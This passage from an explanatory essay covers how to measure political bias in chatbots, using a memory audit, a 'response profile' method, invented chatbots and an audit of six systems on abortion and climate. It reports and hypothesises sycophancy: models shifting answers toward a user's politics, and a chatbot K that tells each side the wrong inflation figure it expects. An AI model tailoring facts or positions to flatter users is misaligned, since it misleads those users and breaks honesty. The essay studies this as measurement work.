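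Memory increased the gap by 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on this scale. Answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT endorsed a candidate outright in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since their sources and tone hardly changed.

This is much more realistic than adding a party label to a questionnaire. The average effect is small, but averages can hide larger changes in some accounts. For a Democrat in Michigan, the answer without memory was rated 0, while the answer with memory recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. One such pair proves little, because answers also vary for reasons other than memory.

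The comparison also tests only the effect of memory. Even with memory off, a model often has access to the user's name and approximate location. The Princeton team calls its analysis preliminary and warns that the figures may change.

### Bias as a response profile

Törnberg and Schimmel propose describing political bias as a response profile instead of a single point on a scale. A tester would map how a chatbot's answers change across realistic users. For each kind of user, the calculation is:

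bias for that user = expected answer to that user − standard

The average bias weights each kind of user by its share of all users. In an invented example, two chatbots answer political questions on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right), with 0 as the standard.

| User | Share of users | Chatbot H | Chatbot J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 40% | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Politics unknown | 20% | −0.5 | 0 |
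| Right-wing | 40% | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Average | | −0.5 | 0 |

H leans slightly left with everyone. J has no bias on average, but it leans further than H with four users in five. J's average also depends on who uses it. If 70% of users were left-wing and 10% right-wing, J's average would be −0.6, further left than H's, even though J had not changed. A tester who asked only as an unidentified user would find no bias in J.

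An answer that depends on the user can still be systematically biased. If J leans right every time a right-wing user asks, its answers to those users consistently depart from the standard. OpenAI already tests a small part of how leanings vary with the user by using prompts with different political slants.

A profile also has to record whether the chatbot takes a position. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) used scripted users who gradually revealed their views in 7,500 conversations with six systems. After small talk, these users asked a political question and pressed twice for a direct answer. He counted answers that presented both sides without choosing one as refusals. He scored answers that took a position on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

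GPT-5.5 took a position in 93% of its answers about abortion. Those answers averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. Google's Gemma 4 never took a position. Claude Opus 4.8 took one in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else, and its positions were moderate on average. If a tester scores every refusal as 5, Claude and Gemma both appear centrist, and the scores hide the fact that Claude took positions more often with strongly conservative users.

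The way a chatbot's answers vary with the user can also change when its average barely does. With refusals scored as 5, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 on abortion and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72. Both versions accommodated conservatives. But when Grok 3 took a position with strongly liberal users, it mostly agreed with them, while Grok 4.3 gave them answers that leaned slightly toward restricting abortion.

A response profile describes a chatbot better than a single score does, but it doesn't replace the other definitions of bias. The tester still has to compare each entry with a standard, such as the facts or a group's opinions, and decide which users are realistic. A profile built from people who introduce themselves as conservative Republicans would probably exaggerate how much answers shift for ordinary users. Princeton's audit suggests this, since it found that memory had only a small effect.

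### A chatbot that flatters every side equally

Suppose chatbot K tells all its users what they already believe, with equal skill and enthusiasm. Half of its users are left-wing and half are right-wing. Prices rose by 4% last year, but left-wing users believe they rose by 2% and right-wing users believe they rose by 6%.

K's answers average 4%, so its bias measured against the truth is zero across all users. But every answer is wrong by two points in the direction the user expects. The bias is zero only because prices happened to rise by 4%. If they had risen by 3%, K's average would be a point too high.

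K agrees with everyone, so its answers match the public's opinions with an alignment score of 1, provided the tester collects answers given to a representative mix of users. But K also presents each group's views to that group as if they were obvious.

Whether a chatbot passes a symmetry test depends on which cases the tester treats as alike. Chatbot K passes if the tester compares opposing requests, because it writes equally good speeches for and against a tax cut. But it fails if the tester sends the same question from two different people and expects the same answer.

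| Standard | Verdict on K |
|---|---|
| The truth, averaged over all users | Unbiased, if the truth lies halfway |
| The truth, for each kind of user | Biased |
| The spread of opinion among users | Unbiased |
| Equal help for opposing requests | Unbiased |
| The same answer whoever asks | Biased |

The last standard suits a question about inflation, because a user's politics don't affect how much prices rose, but it doesn't suit a request to write a speech, where the chatbot needs to know which side to argue. Advice on a personal dilemma falls in between, because the user's values matter but the user's party is a poor guide to them.

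Real systems can keep sycophancy out of some factual answers. Timoneda also scored answers about climate change from 0 to 10, where 10 matched the scientific consensus. For four of the six systems, answers to strong sceptics and strong believers scored almost the same, all above 9.8. These systems readily adapted to users' opinions about pineapple on pizza, so they could be sycophantic but were not about climate change. Gemma 4 also kept to the consensus, but it took no position in nearly half of its answers to sceptics. Grok 4.3 averaged 9.64 when it had no information about the user and 6.78 with strong sceptics.

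Equal flattery would be especially hard to detect, because each of K's users sees only one figure for inflation, the one they expected.
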